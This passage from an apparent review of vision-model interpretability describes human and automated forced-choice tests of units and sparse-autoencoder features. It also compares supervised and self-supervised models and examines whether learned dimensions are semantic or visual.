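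Replacing the ten images with a short written description usually made little difference to participants' accuracy. For clusters with purities above 0.4, participants were right 94% to 99% of the time with descriptions written by people. For SeLa's least pure clusters, descriptions worked better than images (84.2% against 71.8%), because a phrase such as "low quality photo" can clarify what the ten examples have in common. For MoCo's least pure clusters, descriptions worked worse than images (78.3% against 89.8%).

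### The forced-choice test for single units

A dimension gives every image a weight, whereas a cluster only includes or excludes images, so a test of a dimension can show people images from both ends of its range. In the test that Borowski introduced for the units of GoogLeNet, a supervised convolutional network, participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly.

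The 92% accuracy for natural images came from an easy version of this test, in which the new images were also among the most and least activating. With only one strongly activating image for reference, accuracy was 73%. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units from nine models, seven supervised and two image-text. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses. With natural images, people scored about 80% for every model. Scores were no higher for larger models or for models trained on more data, and no model did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

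They then made the test harder for a supervised ResNet-50 and its image-text counterpart. The reference images stayed the same, but the new images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the extreme. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where only 500 images in a set of 50,000 would rank higher. The units that people found easiest in the original test were not reliably the easiest in the harder versions. A high score on the original test may therefore mean only that people recognise a unit's most extreme images.

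### Automatic versions

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed running the test on a computer. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) did this on a large scale in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating reference images, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new images. The function s(q, E) gives the average similarity of a new image to a reference set, according to DreamSim, a model fine-tuned to match human judgements of similarity. The probability of a correct choice is

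$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big)$$

Here the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human scores. Suppose q⁺ has similarity 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.5. The bracket is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5, so the program will probably choose correctly. If the two new images had the same similarities, the bracket would be zero and p would be 0.5. A unit's final score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

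The automatic scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. Zimmermann and colleagues used the scores to pick the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that they predicted would be easiest and hardest. When they ran the test on 236 new participants, people did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

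They then scored more than 70 million units from 835 models, a task that would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The model averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. But every model had at least been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the survey provides little evidence about models trained only by self-supervision.

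Chiaburu and colleagues automated a different test for sparse-autoencoder features and applied it to models including the self-supervised DINOv2. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and captioned each cell. A language model inferred a feature's concept from the captions and activations of five top-activating images, then predicted the feature's activations in other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

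For DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, the average score was 0.08 with one type of sparse autoencoder and 0.43 with another. A low score may therefore be due to the autoencoder rather than the model. People who did the same task agreed moderately with the language model (a correlation of 0.62 across images), but this comparison covered only two features and 14 images. The method may also underrate visual dimensions, because captions leave out much of an image's appearance.

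### Passing the test without understanding the unit

People can sometimes pass the forced-choice test by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new images does too, a participant can infer that the other is probably the right answer without knowing what activates the unit. The automatic version compares the new images with the same weakly activating set, so it can benefit from the same shortcut, and its agreement with human scores does not rule this out.

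In their six-model study, Colin and colleagues tested participants with reference images from the middle of the activation ranking instead of strongly activating ones. These images reveal little about the unit, so participants should have been right 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants and 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants and 1,840 trials). Both results are significantly above chance.

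The table compares these baselines with the scores from the 2023 study.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative reference images | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative reference images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline and conclude that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model, reversing the original ranking. But ResNet-50 starts from a higher baseline, so it has less room to improve. Dividing each model's gain by its largest possible gain leaves the two almost tied. The control is good evidence that raw scores from different models are not comparable, but it does not show which of these two is easier to understand.

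### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests without a wrong answer to eliminate. Both use sparse-autoencoder features from a model's final representation. The researchers chose the features by finding the three that mattered most for classifying each of 559 varied ImageNet photographs. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features.

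In the localisation test, participants studied a feature's top images and heat maps, then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. The description test produced the plausibility, agreement and confidence scores given earlier. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The score for a click depends on the new image's heat map. Let p be the share of the map's pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and p_μ the share that are no hotter than the map's average. The score is

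$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature responds to a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below the average heat. A click at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and a click at the 60th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375.

A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a pixel of average heat, although Colin and colleagues call it the chance level. Random clicks score 0.25 on average when they land below p_μ and 0.75 when they land above it, so their overall average is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ. This equals 0.5 when half the pixels are below the average heat, but 0.35 in the example. Random clicks therefore score lower on average for small, concentrated features.

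Participants who don't understand a feature may still often answer correctly by clicking on the main object, because the features were chosen for their role in recognising objects. Showing people uninformative images and heat maps would measure how much this strategy helps.

### Comparing the six models

The two supervised models, ViT-S and ViT-B, differ mainly in size. Colin and colleagues describe the other four as foundation models, which are large models that people reuse for many tasks. The table gives median localisation scores calculated with two kinds of heat map, RISE and HSIC. The accuracy and similarity figures come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026). Coarse similarity is agreement with human judgements of THINGS objects, and fine similarity is agreement with human judgements of small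 visual differences. All values are percentages.

| Model | Training | Localisation (RISE) | Localisation (HSIC) | ImageNet accuracy | Coarse similarity | Fine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 50.6 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 71.0 | 64.9 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 86.8 |
| DINOv3 | self-supervised | 79.6 | 72.4 | 83.9 | 43.3 | 87.8 |
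| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 83.5 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 40.8 | 85.1 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. ViT-B did significantly better than each of the other four models, but it is the only supervised model of that size, so the localisation result depends heavily on one network. ViT-S trailed ViT-B by almost as much as DINOv3 and CLIP did.

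The results also depend on the choice of heat map. With HSIC maps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remain well behind ViT-B with either kind of map.

The description test supports the general claim better. Both supervised models had higher plausibility and agreement scores than all four foundation models. The researchers calculated the plausibility scores with CLIP, which could favour some models over others, so they repeated the scoring with six other image-text encoders. The supervised models came first every time, but the order of the rest changed. Among the foundation models, CLIP's features ranked highest when scored with CLIP, but below those of DINOv2 and DINOv3 when scored with BLIP, one of the other encoders.

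All seven encoders learned from captions, so they may share a bias towards things captions often mention. The agreement scores avoid this problem because they don't use an image-text model. However, the whole study used features that help recognise ImageNet categories. This may favour models trained on labels, whose features are more likely to match categories people can name.

Unstable autoencoders do not seem to explain the differences. When the researchers retrained each autoencoder, only about half of the features from CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared, compared with 80% for ViT-B and 84% for DINOv2. But no model's localisation score changed by more than 3.3 points when they restricted the analysis to features that reappeared.

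The study gives good evidence that DINOv2's and SigLIP's features are harder to understand than ViT-B's. It gives weaker evidence about foundation models as a group and cannot identify the cause. Colin and colleagues suspect the way foundation models are trained, because the gap appears whether or not a model is trained with captions. But the study included only one supervised model of the same size, ViT-B, so something peculiar to that model could also explain the gap.

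### What goes with interpretability

Models that did well on localisation also tended to do well on description, with correlations of 0.84 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Participants' confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

Locality, or how concentrated a feature's response is, had the strongest link with interpretability. Colin and colleagues measured it for a heat map x with n pixels as

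$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The numerator compares the sum of the values, ‖x‖₁, with the square root of the sum of their squares, ‖x‖₂. For a map with four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1. Locality correlated with localisation at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82.

Part of the link with plausibility could come from the scoring method, because the crops it uses capture a concentrated feature better than a diffuse one. The supervised models still scored higher with whole images, so the crops do not explain the difference between the two groups.

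Coarse similarity correlated with localisation (0.84) and plausibility (0.85), but no correlation with fine similarity was significant. Colin and colleagues take this to mean that people find features easier to understand when a model groups images into broad categories as people do. This is plausible, but the published figures require two corrections.

The study describes its coefficients as Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, but the scores in the table reproduce them only when computed as Pearson correlations. The rank correlation between coarse similarity and localisation is 0.77, which is not significant (exact test, p = 0.10). The study also reports a correlation of 0.85 between coarse similarity and agreement, but its published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.58.

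With only six models, a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The main text reports 27 correlations between interpretability and other properties. After a standard correction for that many tests, only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant.

The small sample also weakens the conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localisation was −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is close to the negative correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models. The same tendency may well be present in both studies, but only the larger one had a big enough sample to detect it.

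### Coordinates compared with dictionary features

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the forced-choice test to compare coordinates with features from a learned dictionary in two supervised convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each coordinate, they took the 300 images that activated it most and split the layer's activations into ten features by non-negative factorisation. They then tested the feature that was most often the strongest across those images.

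To make elimination harder, they ran a second version in which the weakly activating images came from the same or related ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. For instance, if the strongly activating images showed dogs, the weakly activating ones might also show dogs. After looking through the trials, they judged that this only partly solved the problem.

| Network and test | Coordinates | Dictionary features |
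|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features did better than coordinates every time, and for ResNet-50 the advantage grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the categories matched. People also tended to find dictionary features easier to understand in deeper layers, with correlations between score and depth of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG-16. Coordinates showed no significant trend with depth. ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than VGG-16 with dictionary features but not with coordinates.

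*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, 2025) reports a similar result for AlexNet, a supervised network. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than coordinates. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no consistent difference between sparse-autoencoder features and the original coordinates on their automatic measure.

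Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Colin and colleagues built a small dictionary from the top images of each coordinate, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary for a whole layer. Their results are good evidence that a coordinate's top images often contain a clearer theme than the coordinate itself, but they do not show that every dictionary will be easier to interpret.

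There is little direct evidence of how well people understand the coordinates of self-supervised models. In a pilot for the six-model study, 80 DINOv2 coordinates scored 0.56 on average. The description of the pilot does not specify the task, but chance is 0.5 in both the forced-choice and localisation tests, so people seem to have understood these coordinates poorly.

### A test to run

A small forced-choice test with good controls is enough to check a set of labels. It works for coordinates, extracted dimensions and sparse-autoencoder features.

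1. Choose at least 30 dimensions at random, and the same number of random directions from the same layer for comparison.
2. Split the images into two halves, one for reference images and one for new images.
3. Show each participant nine top-weighted reference images, without any low-weighted ones.
4. Add two new images, one from the top of the ranking and one from the middle, and ask which belongs with the nine.
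5. Give other participants the same pair with nine reference images from the middle of the ranking.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new participants, taking the higher-scoring new image from around the 95th percentile.

If the budget is limited, testing more dimensions is better than collecting more answers for each one. In simulations based on the DINOv2 pilot, testing 30 coordinates fully gave a steadier average than testing all 80 with three trials on a single image each.

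The two new images should be alike in ways unrelated to the proposed label. For a "red" dimension, they could be a red cup and a white cup. For a "dog" dimension, the images can't match in category because the label is itself a category, so they could be a dog and a cat on similar grass.

Here are invented results for three dimensions, with 20 answers per condition.

| Dimension | Top reference images | Middle reference images | Top reference images, 95th percentile |
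|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 correct | 10 correct | 17 correct |
| B | 18 correct | 16 correct | 15 correct |
| C | 18 correct | 10 correct | 11 correct |

People seem to understand dimension A, because they need the right reference images to answer correctly and can still recognise less extreme examples. For dimension B, they do almost as well with uninformative references, so they must be inferring the answer from something else about the new images. For dimension C, they recognise only the most extreme images, and any label should include that limit.

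Someone guessing would get at least 15 of 20 answers right about 2% of the time. About one in 50 meaningless dimensions would pass that threshold by luck, so any dimension that matters is worth retesting with new images and new participants. If the random directions do as well as the chosen dimensions, people may be recognising clusters of similar images that almost any direction would pick out.

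## Deciding whether a dimension is semantic or visual

People can recognise a dimension's high-scoring images without knowing whether the dimension depends on what the pictures show or how they look. If the top-weighted images include a fox, a bear and a rabbit, a participant who looks for animals and one who looks for fur will both choose a new picture of a wolf over one of a bucket.

Semantic dimensions group images by a shared concept, such as food or tools, and visual dimensions group them by a shared appearance, such as being green or round. Mahner and colleagues asked raters to classify dimensions by looking at the 64 top-weighted images for each. Raters answered "semantic" if the images shared an object or concept, "visual" if they looked similar without sharing one, "both" if they shared a concept and looked similar, and "neither" if the rater found no pattern. Under these rules,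 a dimension that responds only to the colour green can be labelled "both" if most of the green things in the image set are plants.

"Semantic" and "visual" describe which images a dimension groups, not how the model groups them. An image model receives only pixels, so it has to recognise animals by visible features such as fur, eyes and legs. A dimension for animals counts as semantic if it gives high weights to animals that look very different, like a frog, a swan and a horse, and low weights to things that only resemble animals.

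Ordinary photographs make it hard to tell whether a dimension is semantic or visual, because most animals are furry or feathered and most plants are green. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, ten show animals. Eight of the animals are furry, and the only other furry things are a hat and a rug. A dimension that gives every furry thing a weight of 1 and everything else 0 would have a correlation of 0.78 with being an animal. Eight of its ten highest-scoring images would show animals, so most people would probably label it "animals" and treat the hat and the rug as mistakes.

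### Four tests and their limits

Blind ratings are the most direct test. Raters see a dimension's top-weighted images and choose a label without knowing which model or group of people the dimension came from. This prevents them from favouring the answer they expect, but it can't separate properties that occur together in the images. Raters can also agree by chance. Two raters who each randomly called 80% of dimensions semantic and the rest visual would agree 68% of the time.

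Another test is to predict the dimension's weights from text. A language model turns each object's name or description into a list of numbers, and a regression predicts the weights from these lists. Accurate predictions suggest that the dimension is semantic, since the regression never receives the pictures. But text also carries information about appearance. The numbers for "lime" probably reflect that limes are green, so a regression could predict many of the weights on a dimension that represents only the color green.

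Object names cannot explain differences between photographs of the same object, and Mahner and colleagues use this fact in a measure they call category consistency:

$$\eta^2=\frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

SS_total is the sum of the squared differences between each photograph's weight and the overall average. SS_between is the same sum after replacing each photograph's weight with the average for its object. The result is 1 if all photographs of the same object have the same weight, and 0 if every object has the same average. Three invented dimensions, each with weights for two photographs of each of two objects, show which cases the measure can distinguish.

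| Dimension | Weights for the first object | Weights for the second object | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | red cup 0.9, white cup 0.1 | red sock 0.9, white sock 0.1 | 0 |
| Animal | dogs 0.9 and 0.8 | cups 0.1 and 0 | 0.98 |
| Green | limes 0.9 and 0.8 | strawberries 0.1 and 0 | 0.98 |

For the animal dimension, the dogs average 0.85, the cups 0.05 and all four photographs 0.45. SS_between is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 and SS_total is 0.65, so η² is about 0.98. The green dimension is visual but has the same η², because limes are nearly always green. A high η² is therefore consistent with either a semantic or a visual dimension, although a low one is good evidence that the dimension doesn't follow the kind of object.

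Image edits, such as recolouring a lime, can separate properties that normally occur together, as long as the edit changes nothing else. Editing works less well for separating what kind of thing an object is from how it looks, since an edit can't turn a dog into a non-animal and keep its appearance. Researchers can instead use photographs of exceptions, such as hairless animals or furry objects. The invented example below compares animals and other things, with and without fur, on two dimensions.

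| Photograph | Animal? | Furry? | Dimension P | Dimension Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| frog | yes | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| fur hat | no | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| bucket | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On dimension P, the furry things score 0.7 higher on average than the others, while the animals score only 0.1 higher than the non-animals. On dimension Q, these two differences are swapped. Someone looking at the top images could easily label both dimensions "animals". A real test would need many photographs of each type, because a single photograph of a frog might score low for an unrelated reason, such as a cluttered background.

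The remaining test compares a model's dimension with one extracted from people's judgements of the same objects. The researcher pairs the model's dimension with the human dimension it correlates with best, then looks at images that score high on one and low on the other. Because the comparison covers the whole image set, the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance where the two will differ. These images show where the dimensions differ, but finding out what the model responds to instead may still require editing the images.

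### People and VGG-16 on the same task

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* applied all four tests to the 70 dimensions that VICE found for VGG-16, a supervised network, and compared them with the 68 it found for people. On 48 objects for which people had judged every triplet, the human dimensions captured 82.85% of the variance in similarity, or 91.20% of what any model could explain given the noise in the data.

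Two experts from the researchers' own laboratory rated every dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture or unclear. They did not know whether a dimension came from people or from a network. They agreed 81.86% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements. Five of the 68 dimensions from people (7.35%) and six of the 70 from VGG-16 (8.57%) were rated unclear.

Most of the dimensions in people were semantic and only a few were mixed, whereas most of those in VGG-16 were visual or mixed. VGG-16 also had some semantic dimensions, including ones for food and technology. Its visual dimensions included green and stringy, and a typical mixed one was "green and organic". Several dimensions corresponded to basic shapes, such as round, boxy or tube-like. Earlier research had found that vision models rely more on texture than people do, but these dimensions show that VGG-16 also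 represents shape.

A similar visual bias appeared in a check with text representations, so the result does not depend only on the opinions of two raters. However, the photographs may have contributed to it. People judged one photograph of each object, while VGG-16 processed 13. The network therefore had to place red and white cups, or cups seen from above and from the side, in the same representation, while people never had to compare such images. This gave visual dimensions more opportunity to appear in VGG-16. Repeating the analysis with the 1,854 photographs that people saw would show how much this difference matters.

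The difference also concerns which images a network represents as similar, not whether it can classify them. VGG-16 learned to classify images into 1,000 categories, which is a semantic task, but its last layer before the output groups images largely by appearance. A network can classify a strawberry correctly while representing it as closer to a red ball than to a banana.

### Three checks that seemed to confirm the labels

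Heat maps and synthetic images seemed to fit the labels of VGG-16's dimensions, and editing an object's colour, shape or background mostly changed the weights as expected.

Florian Mahner, the study's first author, says in the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, "All of these strict tests indicated very interpretable dimensions". The later comparison with people gave a less clear result.

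Suppose a dimension labelled "animals" in fact responds to fur. A heat map of a dog would highlight the dog, a synthetic image would show something furry that resembles an animal, and changing the background would barely affect the weight. All three results fit the label "animals", because none of the checks includes an image that separates fur from animals, such as a fur hat or a frog. Heat maps and synthetic images mostly concern the images that score highest on a dimension, and edits test only the alternatives that the researcher has thought of.

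### Matching dimensions that meant different things

To compare people and VGG-16 as a whole, the researchers computed a similarity matrix from each set of dimensions. The similarity of objects i and j is the probability of choosing them as the most similar pair, averaged over every possible third object k:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{m-2}\sum_{k\neq i,j}p(\{i,j\}\mid i,j,k)$$

Here m is the number of objects and p is the softmax rule introduced by Zheng and colleagues. The human and VGG-16 matrices had a correlation of 0.55, so a linear prediction from one matrix would account for about 30% of the variance in the other (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

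The researchers then paired each human dimension with the VGG-16 dimension that correlated with it most strongly, both with and without allowing network dimensions to be reused. The correlations declined gradually from a maximum of 0.80, which suggests that a few dimensions match well and many match only loosely.

The overall similarity came from many dimensions, not just the best-matching pairs. The researchers started with the best-matching VGG-16 dimension, added the others one at a time, and recomputed the correlation with the human matrix after each step. They needed 40 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in representational similarity. This presumably means 95% of what all 70 dimensions explain together, since even the full set leaves most of the variation in the human matrix unexplained.

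A correlation of 0.80 does not establish that two dimensions have the same meaning, since the invented fur dimension correlated at 0.78 with "animal" and meant something different. The same seems to be true of a real pair, the human animal dimension and its VGG-16 counterpart. Animals scored high on the human dimension even where VGG-16 gave them very low weights, and VGG-16 gave high weights to some things that were not animals, including natural objects, cages and mesh. Similarly, the human string dimension was limited to string-like things, while the network's version included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

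The cages have at least two plausible explanations. ImageNet's animal photographs may often include bars or wire, so the network learned to associate them with animals. Or the dimension may respond to a fine, repetitive texture that fur and mesh share. Editing images could help decide between these explanations. If replacing an empty cage's bars with smooth panels lowered its weight, that would suggest the bars were responsible. Photographs of a knitted scarf or a gravel path would show whether other fine textures also score high.

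These mismatches are the study's most useful evidence for anyone interpreting a single dimension. They show that heat maps, synthetic images and successful edits, even together, are not enough to establish that a dimension's label is correct. Because they come from a few selected pairs, we can't use them to estimate how many of VGG-16's semantic-looking dimensions have the same problem.

### Which dimensions drive the choices

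A dimension could be common in a model and still have little effect on the model's choices. The researchers therefore removed each dimension in turn from the list of weights and recorded how much this changed the predicted probability of the choice in a given triplet. They call this change the dimension's relevance for that triplet.

In the earlier example of the dog, the robin and the fire engine, removing "animal" lowers the probability that the fire engine is the odd one out by 0.39, while removing "red" raises it by 0.17. The most relevant dimension is "animal", so the choice would count as driven by a semantic dimension.

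The researchers found the most relevant dimension for each of 10 million random triplets. In people, semantic dimensions dominated even more strongly than in the simple count of dimensions. In VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions were the most relevant. People and the network therefore differed more in their choices than in their lists of dimensions.

People and VGG-16 chose the same odd one out for different reasons in a sizeable fraction of image triplets. Given a strawberry, a cherry and a blue van, for instance, a person might reject the van because it is not food, while a network might reject it because it is not red. Agreement on the odd one out is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same dimensions as people.

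Removing a dimension in this way changes the model fitted to the choices, not the network or person that made them. If two dimensions overlap, like "food" and "fruit", removing one may have little effect because the other still groups the strawberry with the cherry. The labels also come from the raters, so the animal dimension probably counts as semantic even in triplets where it matters because it responds to a cage. This would make VGG-16's choices look more semantic than they are.

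### Other networks and earlier layers

The same raters judged dimensions from four more networks. In all four, visual and mixed dimensions made up a larger share than they did in people. The image-text model CLIP had the smallest visual bias of the four. The VGG-16 study gives two possible reasons, that CLIP learned from captions and that it learned from far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains. This comparison can't separate their effects.

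Whether dimensions are mostly semantic or visual also depends on layer depth. The researchers extracted dimensions from an early, a middle and a late convolutional layer of VGG-16 and found an even stronger visual bias in these layers than in the penultimate layer. Mahner and colleagues also found more semantic content in deeper layers. A researcher looking for visual dimensions should therefore include some earlier layers, and any comparison of two models should use layers at similar depths.

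### What cropping and recolouring leave in the representation

What a self-supervised model learns depends largely on the augmentations used to create two views of each image. A property helps the model match the views if it stays the same in both but differs between images.

A simple calculation makes this concrete. Suppose one coordinate measures the average hue of a picture, which varies between pictures with variance s². Colour distortion adds a separate random amount to each view, with variance n². The correlation of the coordinate between the two views is then

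$$r=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

With s = 1, the correlation is 0.8 under mild distortion (n = 0.5) and 0.2 under strong distortion (n = 2). In Barlow Twins, each coordinate adds (1 − r)² to the first part of the loss, which is 0.04 in the mild case and 0.64 in the strong one. Training can reduce the loss by using the coordinate for a more stable property, such as the outline of an ear. The same reasoning applies to SimCLR, where an unstable hue makes the two matching views less similar.

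Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) give a typical set of alterations for SimCLR in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*. The last column of the table is an inference from how each alteration works. Kataoka and colleagues did not test the effects separately.

| Alteration | Setting | Properties it makes less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop | keeps 8% to 100% of the area | position, size, the outline of a whole object |
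| Change of proportions | width 0.75 to 1.25 times the height | exact proportions |
| Horizontal flip | applied at random | facing left or right |
| Colour distortion | strength 0.5 | exact hue and brightness |
| Greyscale | 20% of views | any colour |

If the greyscale step is independent for each view, both views keep their colour in only 64% of pairs, so a coordinate that relies on colour would fail in about a third of them. But colour distortion usually shifts a whole view at once, so differences between parts of a picture can partly survive. A model might still represent "two strongly contrasting colours" even if it doesn't represent "red".

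Cropping has a less obvious effect, because it could encourage both a visual and a semantic dimension. Two small crops of a cat may show an ear and a paw, which have different outlines but the same fur. Texture is then the easiest property to match, but the network could also match the kind of animal if it can recognise a cat from one part. Both dimensions would give high weights to cats. Backgrounds that fill much of a picture, such as grass or sky, also remain after cropping, which causes the conflict that Cui and colleagues tried to fix.

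In DINO, the student is often trained to predict from a small crop what the teacher computes from most of the picture. This should favour properties of the picture that can be inferred from a part of it, which again include both material and kind. The captions used to train CLIP favour semantic dimensions more directly, since they often mention a dog but seldom which way it is facing.

A scrambled property can still be present in the model. Information about rotation remained in SimCLR's representation h even though it was nearly absent from the projected list z, and the same may be true of colour. Before concluding that a self-supervised model has no colour dimension, a researcher should check which layer they examined and how strongly training distorted colour.

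### Evidence from models trained on images alone

Kataoka and colleagues compared a SimCLR network with a supervised one of the same design, a modified ResNet-18. They used CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs whose 100 categories form 20 broader groups. One group, large carnivores, contains bears, leopards, tigers, wolves and lions. The researchers trained the networks on ten groups, or 50 categories, and tested them on the other 50.

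For each pair of unfamiliar categories, the representations of ten images from each were averaged, and every new image was assigned to the closer average. Chance accuracy is 50%. SimCLR's accuracy was about 89% in a fairly shallow layer and 86% in a deeper one. The supervised network reached about 90% in the deeper layer but did worse in shallow ones. SimCLR therefore separated new categories nearly as well as the supervised network, without learning any labels.

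The researchers then treated two categories as closer the more often a network confused them. They used this measure to sort the 50 categories into ten clusters, which mostly agreed with the ten human-made groups. SimCLR's clusters matched the groups about as well as the supervised network's did, and they included a clear reptile cluster that the supervised network lacked.

A second comparison used the mistakes of 2,750 people who sorted small photographs into ten categories as quickly as possible. Their pattern of confusions had a rank correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with SimCLR's in every layer. The supervised network matched people less well than SimCLR did in its shallow layers and about as well in its deep ones. SimSiam, a self-supervised method that matches two views without negatives, gave results similar to SimCLR's in both comparisons, although it was less accurate at separating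 categories.

Kataoka and colleagues conclude that contrastive representations align well with human semantics and recognition. Their results are good evidence that SimCLR groups related categories, but they don't show that it groups them by meaning. Wolves and bears, for example, belong to the same group, but both are also furry, four-legged and brown or grey. Appearance is a plausible explanation because SimCLR matched the human groups most closely in the shallow layer, where one would expect mostly visual content. A better test would compare related categories that look different, such as a snake and a turtle, with unrelated categories that look alike, such as a snake and a hose.

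The study also measured whole representations, so its results don't show how many dimensions are semantic. Both networks trained with the same crops and colour changes, so comparing them cannot show what effect those alterations had.

Other results on self-supervised models point to a mixture of semantic and visual content. Prince and colleagues found groups of units selective for faces or scenes in a Barlow Twins network, which suggests category content. Laina and colleagues took clusters from MoCo and found that people recognised those with the weakest match to ImageNet categories more easily from example images than from written descriptions. This suggests that the images in each of these clusters share an appearance that is hard to put into words. A dictionary for DINOv2 included a feature for the shadows of dogs, which is hard to call purely semantic or visual.

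The proportions of semantic and visual dimensions in purely self-supervised models are still unsettled. The VGG-16 study discusses networks trained on labels and on captions, and calls for a systematic comparison of other kinds. Mahner and colleagues included SimCLR, MoCo, Barlow Twins and DINO among their 162 models, but their main results combine the ratings for all kinds of model. The VGG-16 figures are a poor substitute because self-supervised training could shift the proportions in either direction. Training without labels removes one reason to group a frog with a horse, which could make a model more visual than VGG-16, but strong colour distortion during training removes one of the simplest visual cues, which could make it less visual.

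Filling this gap would not require training new networks, because Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 models, with 50 for each model in the main comparison. Blinded raters could label the 200 dimensions from SimCLR, MoCo, Barlow Twins and DINO, along with the human dimensions. Adding a supervised network with each architecture would show whether any difference came from training or architecture.

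### Do people also rely on appearance?

The contrast between people's semantic dimensions and networks' visual ones may come from comparing two different abilities. People can recognise an object from a brief glimpse, perhaps largely by its appearance, and VGG-16 also classifies an image in one quick pass. Someone choosing the odd one out, however, has time to think about what the objects are for and where they belong, which VGG-16 cannot do. A fairer comparison might use human judgements made under time pressure.

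The VGG-16 study leaves open whether people's rapid recognition has a similar visual bias. It argues that even if it does, the network would still be a poor model of human similarity judgements. This argument is sound, but it narrows the conclusion. The study shows that VGG-16's dimensions differ from those behind people's considered judgements of similarity, not that people and networks see objects in fundamentally different ways.

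The comparison by Kataoka and colleagues partly fits the objection. Their participants had to answer quickly, and they confused categories in much the same way as networks that had learned only from images. People who quickly mistake one kind of animal for another are probably relying on appearance, which networks can also use. But the correlations between human and network confusions were measured on ten categories of tiny photographs, and the 0.55 for VGG-16 was measured on 1,854 objects, so we can't compare them to find out whether time pressure makes people more like networks.

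The instructions given to participants also matter. Someone picking the odd one out from a dog, a brown teddy bear and a goldfish would choose the teddy bear if they judged by what the things are, and the goldfish if they judged by appearance. Telling participants to judge by appearance alone would presumably make the dimensions derived from their choices more visual. The VGG-16 study includes a supplementary analysis of how instructions affect people's choices, and calls for more work on the role of instructions in comparisons between people and networks.

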